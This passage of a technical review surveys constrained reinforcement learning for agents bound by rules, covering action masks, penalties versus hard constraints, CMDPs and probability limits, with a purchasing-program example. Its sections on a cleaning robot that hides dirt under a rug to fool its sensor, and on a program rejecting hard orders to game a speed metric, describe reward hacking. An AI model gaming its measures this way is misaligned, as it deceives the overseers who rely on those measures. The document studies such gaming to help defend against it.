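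They object to learning the mask from penalties, because validity is a fixed fact and a penalty mixes it with a noisy reward. In their model, each attempt reveals an exact score, and the action is valid if the score is positive. The score is a known linear function of $d$ unknown numbers, so the agent can sort actions into certainly valid, certainly invalid and undecided, and it never needs to repeat a known violation. A sensible algorithm makes at most $d$ mistakes. If an episode has $H$ steps worth at most 1 each, the total loss is at most $dH$, or 160 for $d=16$ and $H=10$. In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid losing nearly a quarter of that.

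The order of the attempts matters too. An optimistic algorithm tries whatever might lead to the highest reward, often at the first step, where a failure loses the whole episode's reward. The paper's planning algorithm looks for a point where it can test the same action and lose less. In one example, the agent can follow a safe route and test the doubtful action at the end, so the test loses it one or two points instead of ten. In simulations where a new mask resembled an old one, as it might after a small amendment to a rule, the planning algorithm lost less than the optimistic one in almost every setting.

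In the model, the loss from a violation equals the reward left in the episode. That is reasonable when a design fails in a simulator, but an unlawful payment can cost far more than the rest of the day's work is worth. Outside a simulator, the agent should treat undecided actions as forbidden until a slow check or a person has cleared them. Learning would also be slower than in the theory, since a compliance officer who refuses an order rarely gives an exact score.

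### Masks made from the agent's own habits

Rules can be derived from what a good agent already does. Liu Hung Ming (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tried this on a standard task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, with a maximum return of 500. The method divides the states into 256 kinds. If the agent has usually taken the same action in one kind of state, that action becomes the rule, and the mask then permits no other action there.

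In a pilot with two training runs, the return fell from 500 to 121.3 in one and rose from 131.0 to 162.5 in the other. The rules covered only 0.41% and 6.98% of the test steps, so the pilot is weak evidence either way. A second study lowered the required consistency from 90% to 70% and used eight runs. Returns rose in three and fell in five, and the average fell from 327.0 to 271.6. Four of the unmasked agents had reached 500 and could only stay there or fall, so some of this pattern would probably appear between any two sets of training runs.

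The feedback loop Liu found is more convincing than the returns. Every 50 episodes, the system rebuilt its rules from the agent's log, which by then included actions the mask had forced. Suppose the agent pushed left in 8 of 10 visits to one type of state. That passes the 70% threshold, so the mask forces a left push on the next 90 visits. The log now shows left pushes in 98 of 100 visits, although the agent has not tried a right push again. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from the mask, and the system withdrew no rules in any of the eight runs.

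The agent couldn't correct the rules through learning either. A masked step leaves only one action, with probability 1 and log-probability 0, so the step contributes nothing to the gradient. This happened in 37% to 74% of training steps. In one run, the network scored 486.4 on its own and 96.1 with the rules overriding it. Liu shows that both mechanisms were present but doesn't say how much harm each did.

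A company that turns last year's approvals into this year's rules is exposed to this loop, but rules taken from a statute are not, because they don't come from the agent's log. The company could break the loop by flagging every step where the mask left only one option and excluding those steps from later evidence.

### The nearest feasible joint action

Correction is harder when several agents decide together. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (Dong, 2025) models reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy, as a process called R-CMASP. Separate agents handle pricing, capital and the portfolio, and solvency rules and internal norms determine which joint actions are feasible. According to a lemma in the paper, moving the probability of each infeasible joint action to the closest feasible one makes any joint policy compliant and leaves the probabilities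 of feasible actions unchanged.

The second claim can't hold wherever probability moves. Suppose the policy gives 0.5 to an infeasible offer, 0.3 to a feasible offer and 0.2 to declining. If the feasible offer is the closest feasible action, it receives the infeasible offer's 0.5 and its probability rises to 0.8. If both feasible actions kept their original probabilities, the total would be only 0.5. The construction does provide a weaker guarantee that no feasible action becomes less likely and that nothing changes where the policy was already compliant.

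The lemma also assumes that a closest feasible action exists. With a finite list of actions, one exists as long as the list is never empty, but "closest" still needs a definition. Suppose the agents want to take 40% of a risk at a rate of 8%, and the rules would allow either 30% at 8% or 40% at 11%. The second option is closer in percentage points (3 against 10), but the first is closer as a proportion of the original figure, since it cuts the share by a quarter while the second raises the rate by three eighths. Taking a smaller share shrinks the business, and charging a higher rate may lose the client, so how to measure distance is a commercial decision that the specification has to state.

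Dong's experiments don't test the lemma. On 500 synthetic contracts, the capital, portfolio and governance agents enforced the limits by sending each other objections and constraints until the proposal changed. Disabling the governance and human-oversight agents raised the share of contracts flagged for human attention from 18% to 27%.

### When no action is allowed

The €14,000 order is still waiting at two in the morning. The program can't approve it without a signature, a contract forbids rejecting it without a manager's consent, and no manager is on duty to receive an escalation. The set of permitted actions $A(s)$ is therefore empty, and the mask formula divides zero by zero. A common implementation, which Huang and Ontañón describe, replaces the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number such as −100,000,000. If every action gets the same replacement, the scores are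 all equal, and the program picks one of the forbidden actions at random.

Much of the theory assumes this case never arises. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, assumes that every safe state has a safe way to continue. Reboul and colleagues redrew any random mask that left no valid action, and gave their agents an abort action that ignores the mask. A written specification needs a similar abort action, and someone has to check that it is lawful in every state where the program might use it. Holding the order until eight o'clock may be harmless or may breach a delivery contract. In medicine, doing nothing is a treatment decision, and withholding insulin can be as dangerous as giving too much.

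*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out four fallback steps for a robot to try in order until one succeeds: stop safely, back up to the last state that had an allowed action, search again with more candidates, and call a human operator. The paper assumes that the safe stop is always available, so a robot following the sequence literally would stop and never call anyone. A specification should therefore say what counts as success, how long the agent may stay in the fallback, and who takes over after that. The paper recommends that developers report how often a robot uses each step, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is of little use.

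The log should also record why the fallback ran. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reports that one safety filter for adaptive cruise control fell back on its emergency action 1,224 times in 90,000 simulated steps. In 812 cases, no allowed action existed. Testing the hardest braking was enough to establish this, because if that broke a limit, every gentler action did too. In the other 412, an allowed action existed but the solver failed to return one. Too small a gap to the car ahead coincided with 439 of the 812 cases and none of the solver failures. A better solver would remove the solver failures, but the other cases require changing the limits or having the car slow down earlier.

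## The reward, and whether a rule can be written into it

A mask determines which actions the purchasing program can take, and the reward determines which of those it learns to prefer. Designers could also try to put the rules into the reward by subtracting a penalty for each breach, so that they don't need separate constraints. Besanson argues that finite penalties can't generally replace hard constraints. The argument is sound but narrower than it first appears. Rules that allow a limited number of breaches provide a stronger case against penalties.

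### What a reward declaration contains

Besanson allows goals to be combined using explicit weights or a strict order of priority, and the two methods can favour different suppliers. Suppose the company wants low prices and punctual deliveries. With weights, it might count each day of delay as €200. A supplier that is €500 cheaper then wins if it is two days slower but loses if it is three days slower. With a strict order that puts punctuality first, the cheaper supplier loses even if it is only an hour slower and saves €50,000.

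A strict order also needs a rule for when two options count as tied. Expected delays are rarely exactly equal (2.31 and 2.32 days, for example, are not), so the program would hardly ever compare prices. Treating delays within half a day of each other as equal would let it compare prices more often, but can produce a cycle. Suppose suppliers A, B and C have delays of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 days, and the slower ones are cheaper. B beats A on price, C beats B on price, and A beats C on punctuality. Rounding each delay to a whole day avoids the cycle.

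Changing the time horizon can reverse a decision, as the discount factor did for disputed orders. A supplier that charges €8,000 a month for six months and €13,000 after that is cheaper over six months than one that charges a steady €10,000, but more expensive over two years. The relative penalties for the two kinds of error determine how sure the program must be before it approves an order, as in the dosing example. Besanson also asks for a credit assignment rule, which links a late result to the action that caused it. If a dispute arrives thirty days after an approval, it should count against that approval rather than the program's actions on the day of the dispute.

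The last item is an integrity check, which Besanson requires alongside any reward that stands in for the real goal. The reason is Goodhart's principle, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once someone optimises it. If the purchasing program earns reward for closing orders within a day, it can raise its score by rejecting the difficult ones. The company could count how many rejected orders a department resubmits and a manager then approves. That count is best kept out of the reward, because otherwise the program would optimise it too.

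### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example of the problem. A simulated robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, up to 24. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and either raises the count.

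An agent trained only on the sensor's count scored 23. It covered two cells and delivered nothing to the bin. Osei then subtracted 2 from the reward whenever the agent covered dirt or ended the 40-step episode still carrying some. An agent trained on this reward also scored 23 on the sensor's count, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Telling the two agents apart therefore requires a separate count of deliveries.

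Osei calls the second method constrained reinforcement learning, but it uses a fixed penalty inside the reward. Covering a cell earns a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, so the agent now loses 1 point by doing it. The penalty may not explain the whole improvement. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of cleaning cells rather than covering them. In an earlier version, the software gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards the first agent's.

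Osei also proves that, in this grid, the gain in the sensor's count equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. A hard cap of $K$ penalised events would therefore guarantee that the number of deliveries in every episode is at least the gain minus $K$, although the experiments didn't test such a cap. The second agent gained 3 and delivered 2, so it had one penalised event. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have ended the episode holding dirt, yet Osei describes its policy as free of abandonment.

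The discount factor is a likely explanation. At 0.95 per step, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 or more steps later counts for less than the immediate reward of 1 for picking up the dirt. The agent's state also omits the step number, so it can't tell when the episode will end. The evidence comes from a single layout, and the first agent's figures are slightly inconsistent, because a score of 23 implies a gain of 3 but the published check of the identity records 2.

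### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for recording what a system optimises and how that changes. It covers any system whose developers keep retraining it on its own results, whether or not they use reinforcement learning. The table lists the document's six sections, with invented entries for the purchasing program.

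| Section | Headings | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Organisation, deployment dates, contact | Finance department, in use since 1 October |
| Optimization intent | Goal of reinforcement, performance metrics, oversight metrics, failure modes | Speed and savings are in the reward; resubmitted orders are monitored outside it |
| Institutional interface | Involved agencies, stakeholders, computation footprint, explainability, recourse | How a supplier can contest a rejection |
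| Implementation | Reward, algorithm and environment details, measurement, data flow, limitations, engineering artifacts | €200 per day of delay, and how the company arrived at that figure |
| Evaluation | Evaluation environment, offline evaluations, validity, performance standards | Results on last year's orders in a simulator |
| System maintenance | Reporting cadence, update triggers, changelog | Review every quarter, or when resubmissions exceed 5% |

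An integrity check fits naturally under the "oversight metrics" heading, where designers list the measures they monitor but leave out of the reward, and explain why. Gilbert and colleagues regard the changelog as the main difference from other machine-learning documentation. If the company raises the price of a day's delay from €200 to €300, a reader can use the changelog to find out when and why, and compare the program's behaviour before and after.

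The format has no heading for constraints, so legal rules would probably go under performance standards. Its entries are prose, which a gate can't execute, so it would accompany a machine-checkable specification and explain the choices in it.

There is little sign that others have adopted the format. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the published examples themselves: reports on Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot (in correspondence with its designers), the game-playing program MuZero, the MovieLens film recommender and the traffic-control project Flow. The project's website, Reward Reports, lists no outside organisation that uses the format. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* teaches it, but Lambert worked at Hugging Face, so this isn't independent adoption. Companies may, however, keep such reports internally.

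### When a penalty can enforce a ban

Besanson's counterexample has two actions. The safe action earns 0. The risky action earns $G$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it breaks a hard rule and incurs a penalty $M$. Its expected reward is

$$(1-\varepsilon)G-\varepsilon M,$$

which is above zero whenever

$$\varepsilon<\frac{G}{G+M}.$$

With $G=10$ and $M=1{,}000$, the threshold is about 1%. If the true chance of a breach is 0.1%, the risky action has an expected reward of 8.99, and the best policy takes it every time. Raising $M$ lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero, so under any finite penalty the risky action is still worthwhile when a breach is unlikely enough. A constrained MDP with a budget of zero excludes the risky action for any $G$ and any $\varepsilon$ above zero.

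The argument fixes $M$ and then picks $\varepsilon$. Designers who already know $\varepsilon$ can do the reverse and choose any

$$M>\frac{G(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $G=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, any penalty above 9,990 is enough.

The same holds for any MDP with finitely many states and actions, as long as the designers know it fully and at least one policy complies with the rule. Such an MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same state. Let $c$ be the smallest expected number of breaches, discounted like the reward, among the deterministic policies that break the rule, and let $D$ be the largest difference in return between any two policies. A penalty above $D/c$ per breach makes every rule-breaking deterministic policy worse than every compliant one. A random policy that breaks the rule can't be optimal either,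 because an optimal random policy only mixes actions that are already optimal. Compliant policies never incur the penalty, so the best of them is optimal.

Besanson accepts that some rewards can represent a constraint. But a single penalty chosen without knowing $\varepsilon$ fails if the designers can't put a lower limit on $\varepsilon$. If they had a short list of possible values, the largest penalty needed for any of them would work for all of them. Regulated companies often don't know $\varepsilon$. For example, nobody knows the exact chance that a new supplier is a front for a sanctioned one.

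The penalty also depends on $G$. If the business grows and the risky action earns 100 instead of 10, the required penalty rises from 9,990 to 99,900. The designers then have to revise the penalty even though the law hasn't changed, which they wouldn't have to do if the rule were a separate constraint.

Large penalties for rare events are also hard to learn from. With $M=20{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the risky action is worth about −10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 632. The agent would need roughly 16,000 trials, including about 16 breaches, to be reasonably confident that the risky action is worse than the safe one. After 500 trials, there is a 61% chance that it has seen no breach. A constrained MDP does not avoid this problem if the agent has to estimate the cost from the same trials.

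A budget of zero can also forbid too much. Almost every payment has some tiny chance of reaching a fraudster, so a program with a zero budget for payments to fraudsters could approve almost none. A workable rule bans something the program can check beforehand, such as paying a supplier whose bank account no one has verified.

### A budget above zero

Suppose the company lets the program skip competing quotes on at most 20% of orders. Skipping them earns a reward of 10 and uses one unit of the budget, while asking for quotes earns and uses nothing. The best policy skips quotes with probability 0.2, which gives an average reward of 2 per order.

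Replacing the limit with a penalty $\lambda$ for each skip cannot make the intended policy the only optimum. Skipping is then worth $10-\lambda$, so the program always skips if $\lambda$ is below 10 and never skips if it is above 10. At exactly 10, both choices are worth the same, so the 20% mix is optimal, but so is every other mix, including one that skips quotes on every order.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains why this happens in general. The setting has finitely many states and actions, one discount factor for all rewards and a fixed distribution of starting states. Any fixed penalty turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. But in a constrained MDP, every deterministic policy may be worse than the best randomized one. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that the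 right fixed penalties solve the problem. Training can still reach the right mix if it keeps readjusting the penalty as the policy changes.

A policy that chooses at random is hard to defend to a supplier who lost an order. Szepesvári raises the same concern about accountability, and notes that in a problem with $n$ constraints some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states. With only the quotes rule, the program would therefore need to randomise in at most one kind of case. Avoiding randomness altogether makes the problem harder to solve, because checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for all large problems.

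The program has less need to randomize when orders differ. Suppose the saving from skipping quotes is spread evenly between 0 and 20 across orders. With a penalty of 16, the program skips quotes exactly when the saving exceeds 16, which is on 20% of orders, and it doesn't need to randomize. But if prices rise and the savings range up to 25, the program skips quotes on 36% of orders under the same penalty. A penalty of 16 therefore matches the company's intended 20% limit only at the original prices.

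### What the theorems prove

These examples are relevant to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Later results on the hypothesis depend heavily on what counts as a goal and what it means for a reward to express one.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current step, can express. This holds whether the task is given as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of fixed-length runs. Suppose, for example, that a dual-sourcing rule requires the company to use different suppliers, X and Y, for its northern and southern warehouses, but either supplier can serve either warehouse. The reward adds up a score for each warehouse's supplier. If "X north, Y south"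 and "Y north, X south" both reach the maximum total $V$, then the four scores sum to $2V$. "X for both" and "Y for both" use the same four scores, so their totals also sum to $2V$. Neither can exceed $V$, so both equal $V$, and the forbidden policies are optimal too.

The proof assumes a finite environment, deterministic policies and a discount factor that belongs to the environment, so it does not apply to the 20% mix. Abel and colleagues also require more than a regulator usually does. The company could satisfy the dual-sourcing rule with a reward that favours X in the north and Y in the south, and would lose only the freedom to leave the choice open. Alternatively, it could add the northern choice to the state, so that the reward for the southern choice can depend on it.

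They also give a polynomial-time method that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The method needs a complete model of the environment. One reward may not work for several environments, even if each has a suitable reward of its own. This is a more general version of the problem with an unknown $\varepsilon$.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including stochastic ones. They prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if that ranking is equivalent to ranking policies by a weighted sum of those rewards. A single reward therefore cannot express the goal of maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. It also cannot express a strict order of priorities, so the two kinds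 of declaration that Besanson allows are not interchangeable.

They note that for any deterministic policy that depends on the current state, some reward makes that policy optimal. They ask for the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum. For example, the penalty of 20,000 makes the risky action worth about −10. A policy that takes it 1% of the time scores −0.1, while a policy that never takes it but wastes 1 unit per step on delays scores −1. The optimal policy under this reward is compliant, but of these two imperfect policies, the one that breaks the rule scores higher. If training stops early, the company may well end up with that one.

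Skalse and Abate also study rules about what an agent could do, such as a rule that it must always be able to return to where it started. A company might similarly require that every order remain cancellable until delivery, even if nobody cancels it. An ordinary reward can express such a rule for any one environment with known transitions, but no single ordinary reward expresses it in all environments unless the rule doesn't really depend on the transitions.

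Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, without assuming that the environment is Markov. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: the preferences compare any two options.
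- Transitivity: they contain no circles like the one among the three suppliers.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by that step's discount.

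Their example of a constrained MDP violates independence. To put it in terms of the purchasing program, suppose the program maximises average savings while its compliance score must average at least zero. Option A saves 0.5 with a compliance score of 0, and option B saves 1 with a score of −1. Only A is allowed, so the company prefers it. If each option is then mixed half and half with option C, which saves nothing and has a score of +1, A's mix saves 0.25 with a score of 0.5, and B's mix saves 0.5 with a score of 0. Both mixes are allowed, so the company now prefers B's because it saves more.

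The preference reverses because an average lets good conduct in one place offset bad conduct in another. The best policy can also depend on where runs begin. In an example from Szepesvári, the agent should avoid a tempting action a third of the time if 60% of runs start in the state where it is available, and three quarters of the time if 80% do.

An absolute ban breaks continuity instead. Suppose A complies and saves 10, B complies and saves 5, and C breaks the rule. A gamble between A and C is worse than B if it has any chance of ending in C, and better than B if it has none, so no gamble is exactly as good as B, though continuity requires one. This is close to Besanson's counterexample, because the axioms cover every probability, however small. In a finite model that the designers know, the expected number of breaches has a minimum above zero across all deterministic policies that break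 the rule, so a finite penalty works there.

### Stating a rate and letting training find the weight

For most designers, the more immediate, practical difficulty is finding suitable penalties, even where they exist. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard this is in a video game. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. The team tried seven penalty weights for each rule, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

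With only the marker rule, all seven weights produced compliant agents, and many of these also did the task well. With the marker and lava rules together, 2 of the 49 combinations of weights gave an agent that complied and performed well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did. The agent ignored the rules when the weights were too low and was distracted from its task when they were too high.

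Roy and colleagues propose that designers write each rule as a test that returns 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, and state how often it may occur. The training algorithm then adjusts each rule's weight. A limit such as "on lava at most 1% of the time" is easier to understand than "a penalty of 2 per step on lava", because the effect of a penalty depends on the other rewards. To require a behaviour instead of forbidding it, the designer swaps the 1 and the 0.

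The method handled each of five rules when it was imposed alone. With all five at once, the agent obeyed them but stopped trying to reach the goal, because it had found a safe routine that it couldn't leave without temporarily breaking a rule. Roy and colleagues then added the task as another constraint, requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and the agent learned to satisfy all the constraints. The approach also worked with four rules in a larger, more realistic game world, after up to 50 million training steps.

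The comparison with hand-set penalties isn't quite even, because each agent in the search trained for 3 million steps and the agents with five rules trained for 10 million. Some of the 343 agents that failed might have succeeded with more training. Still, a designer who sets weights by hand has to repeat the search whenever a rule changes, while a designer who states rates only has to change one number and retrain.

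Expressing rules as rates is a limitation for regulated agents. A rate may suit the quotes rule, but a purchasing program that avoids sanctioned suppliers on 99% of its orders breaks the law on the other 1%.

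## Limits written as numbers: costs, budgets and probabilities

A rule that tolerates some breaches needs a numerical limit, but the same number can mean different things. "At most 5%" might refer to the share of days with a breach, the chance of any breach in a year, or what happens in the worst 5% of years. Reinforcement learning has a formulation for each, and most build on the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

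### The constrained MDP

Kushwaha and colleagues take the standard form from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. A CMDP adds to an MDP one or more cost functions $c_i(s,a)$, each with a budget $d_i$. The agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m.$$

The cost function determines what the budget limits. If $c$ is 1 on every day with a breach, the budget limits the number of such days. If $c$ is the excess in euros, one breach of €50,000 uses as much budget as fifty of €1,000.

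The budget also has to be in discounted units. A company that tolerates breaches on 2% of days and uses $\gamma=0.99$ needs a budget of $0.02/(1-0.99)=2$. Discounting gives later breaches less weight, so a breach on the first day counts as 1 and a breach on day 250 as about 0.08. An agent could exploit this by delaying its breaches until late in the year. Few laws discount in this way, so a limit per calendar year is better written over a fixed 250 days with $\gamma=1$ for the cost.

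Training software keeps cost and reward apart. In Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated test tasks, the function that advances the simulation returns six items at each step, including cost. PowerZoo, which simulates power grids, can return cost the same way or put it in a dictionary of extra information, for algorithms that expect the usual five items. An algorithm that never reads the dictionary will train without the constraint, and the mistake won't show in its reward curve. MASA's *Labels, Costs, and Infos* describes a design in which one function turns an observation into labels and another turns the labels into a cost. For the purchasing program, the labels might be "over €10,000" and "unsigned". A lawyer could then review the second function without understanding the first.

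### Solving it as a linear program

If the CMDP is small and the transition probabilities are known, a linear program solves it exactly. Instead of choosing a policy directly, the solver chooses how often each action occurs in each state:

$$x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a).$$

These frequencies sum to 1. Reward and cost are both linear in them, so the problem becomes

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,d_i,$$

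$$\sum_b x(s,b)-\gamma\sum_{u,b}x(u,b)\,P(s|u,b)=(1-\gamma)\,\rho(s)\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states and $u$ runs over the states the agent may have come from. The last line requires the agent to be in each state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there. The policy follows by division, $\pi(a|s)=x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$.

The program from Kushwaha and colleagues omits the factor $(1-\gamma)$ from the budget line. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes it, and anyone who copies the program should add it. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a budget of 2, the right-hand side should be 0.02. Without the factor it is 2, and since the left-hand side can't exceed 1 when costs are at most 1, the program would permit a breach every day.

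Suppose 30% of the purchasing program's orders are urgent. Skipping competing quotes saves 10 on an urgent order and 4 on a routine one, and the program may skip them on at most 20% of all orders. The policy from the linear program uses the whole allowance on urgent orders, skipping quotes at random for two thirds of them and never for routine ones. A single constraint never requires randomising in more than one kind of case. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a similar limit holds even with infinitely many states.

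### Raising a price until the budget is met

Most practical problems have too many states for a linear program, and nobody knows $P$. The Lagrangian method replaces the constraint with a price $\lambda$ on cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. The algorithm improves the policy for a while on that reward, runs it to estimate its cost, and then adjusts the price:

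$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\beta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violation, which rises while the policy is over budget and can fall once it is under.

The final price is useful to the company because it shows how much one more permitted skip would save. In the quotes example it is 10, because the extra skip would go to an urgent order. If the cap were 40%, the allowance would already cover every urgent order and some routine ones, so the extra skip would go to a routine order and the price would be 4.

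Getting the policy to settle at that price is harder. When the price is just below 10, the best policy skips quotes on every urgent order, which puts the program at 30% and raises the price. When the price is just above 10, the best policy skips none, and the price falls twice as fast as it rose, because the program is 20 points under the cap instead of 10 points over. Training therefore spends two thirds of its time at 30% and one third at 0%. The average is exactly 20%, but the company deploys a single policy, which will be at either 30% or 0%.

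Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions and found that the policy settled on the right mix of actions only when the Lagrange multiplier, which weights the constraint, adjusted faster than the policy did. When the multiplier was slower, the policy kept swinging between extremes. He was somewhat surprised that nearly all the papers using two speeds make the multiplier the slower one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the swings to delay, and adds a quadratic penalty that responds to a violation at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes other versions in which the multiplier responds to the current error and its trend as well as to the accumulated error.

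These remedies reduce the swings but don't guarantee that the policy stays within budget during training. Constrained policy optimisation, a method from 2017, tries to do that by predicting the cost of each update and limiting how far the policy can move. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, the excess over the budget is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted size of the update and $\epsilon$ measures how much the new policy's actions can change the expected cost in any one state. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 140, although the total discounted cost can never exceed 100. The method may do much better than this in practice, but for long tasks the guarantee itself is empty.

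### Different limits on the same breaches

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint. The formulations differ mainly in whether the limit applies to an average over runs or to every run, and whether it applies to a total or to each step.

Two trading agents, each simulated for 100 years, illustrate the differences. The steady agent has five breach days every year. The erratic agent has none in 95 years and 100 in each of the other five. Let $C$ be the number of breach days in a year, and let $c_t$ be 1 if day $t$ has a breach and 0 otherwise.

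| Limit | In symbols | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five breach days a year on average | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le 5$ | Passes | Passes |
| A 5% chance of any breach in a year | $\Pr(C\ge 1)\le 0.05$ | Fails (100%) | Passes |
| An average of ten in the worst 5% of years | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}(C)\le 10$ | Passes (5) | Fails (100) |
| Never more than five in a year | $\Pr(C\le 5)=1$ | Passes | Fails |
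| No breach on any day | $\Pr(c_t=0)=1$ for every $t$ | Fails | Fails |

A limit on the expected total, the standard limit in a CMDP, does not distinguish between the agents. *SteinGate* (2026) objects that under such a limit a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs. Testing may not expose the erratic agent either. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers can only estimate an expected cost from a finite number of runs. A test of ten simulated years has a 60% chance of containing none of the erratic agent's bad years.

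A limit on an expected value can also permit a plan that nobody would accept halfway through. Suppose a fund enters one of two markets with equal probability and stays there. Each breach day earns 10 in the first market and 1 in the second. If the budget is five expected breach days, the best plan is ten breach days in the first market and none in the second, so an inspector who visits the first market finds twice the budgeted number. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that limits on expected frequencies can make the only optimal policy violate Bellman's principle, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from whatever state the agent reaches. Limits on the frequencies within each run don't have this defect.

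### Which limits convert into which

Some of these limits imply others. The chance of at least one breach can't exceed the expected number of breaches, so a CMDP that limits expected breaches to 0.05 also limits the chance of any breach to 5%. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, because it also excludes policies that a 5% limit on the chance of a breach would allow. For example, it excludes the erratic agent, which has a 5% chance of a bad year but five expected breach days.

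Kushwaha and colleagues go further and treat the expected cost as "essentially" the probability of failure if the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise. This works if a run can fail only once and the cost is not discounted. With $\gamma=0.99$, a failure on day 200 counts as about 0.13, so a limit of 0.05 would allow a 37% chance of failing on that day.

Wachi and colleagues also convert limits on a total into limits on each step. Each step's cost must not exceed the remaining budget, which the system updates at every step, much as the state-augmentation methods do. They conclude that per-step limits are the more general form, both for limits on averages and for limits that must hold with certainty. But the conversion works only if each step's threshold can depend on earlier costs. Thresholds fixed in advance impose a different rule. For example, an agent with five breach days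 in January obeys a limit of five a year but breaks a limit of one in every fifty days.

Tail risk isn't among the seven. Its usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) defines as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_u\left\{u+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-u)^+\bigr]\right\},$$

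where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values with zero. In words, it is the average cost in the worst $1-\alpha$ of runs. If this is at most $b$ for $\alpha=0.95$, the overall average is at most $b$ too, and the chance of exceeding $b$ is at most 5%. Neither implication works in reverse.

Kushwaha and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the size of the bad tail, so they would write CVaR at 5% for what is CVaR at 95% in the robot paper. A developer who puts 0.05 into the formula above gets the average over the worst 95% of runs, which is close to the ordinary average. Specification writers should therefore write out "the worst 5% of years".

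Limits on expected total cost, the probability of a breach and the tail average are equivalent when the limit is zero. Costs can't be negative, so if the expected total is zero, the probability of any breach and the tail average are also zero. The choice of formulation matters when the limit is above zero.

### Training for a probability

Work published in the autumn of 2026 deals with the limit on probability, which is harder to train for. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, explain that a limit on the probability of exceeding a budget depends on the whole run, so it doesn't fit the linear program. Their solution adds the remaining budget $b$ to the state and calculates the chance of overspending backwards from the end:

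$$q(s,b,t)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\;q\bigl(s',\,b-c(s,a),\,t+1\bigr),$$

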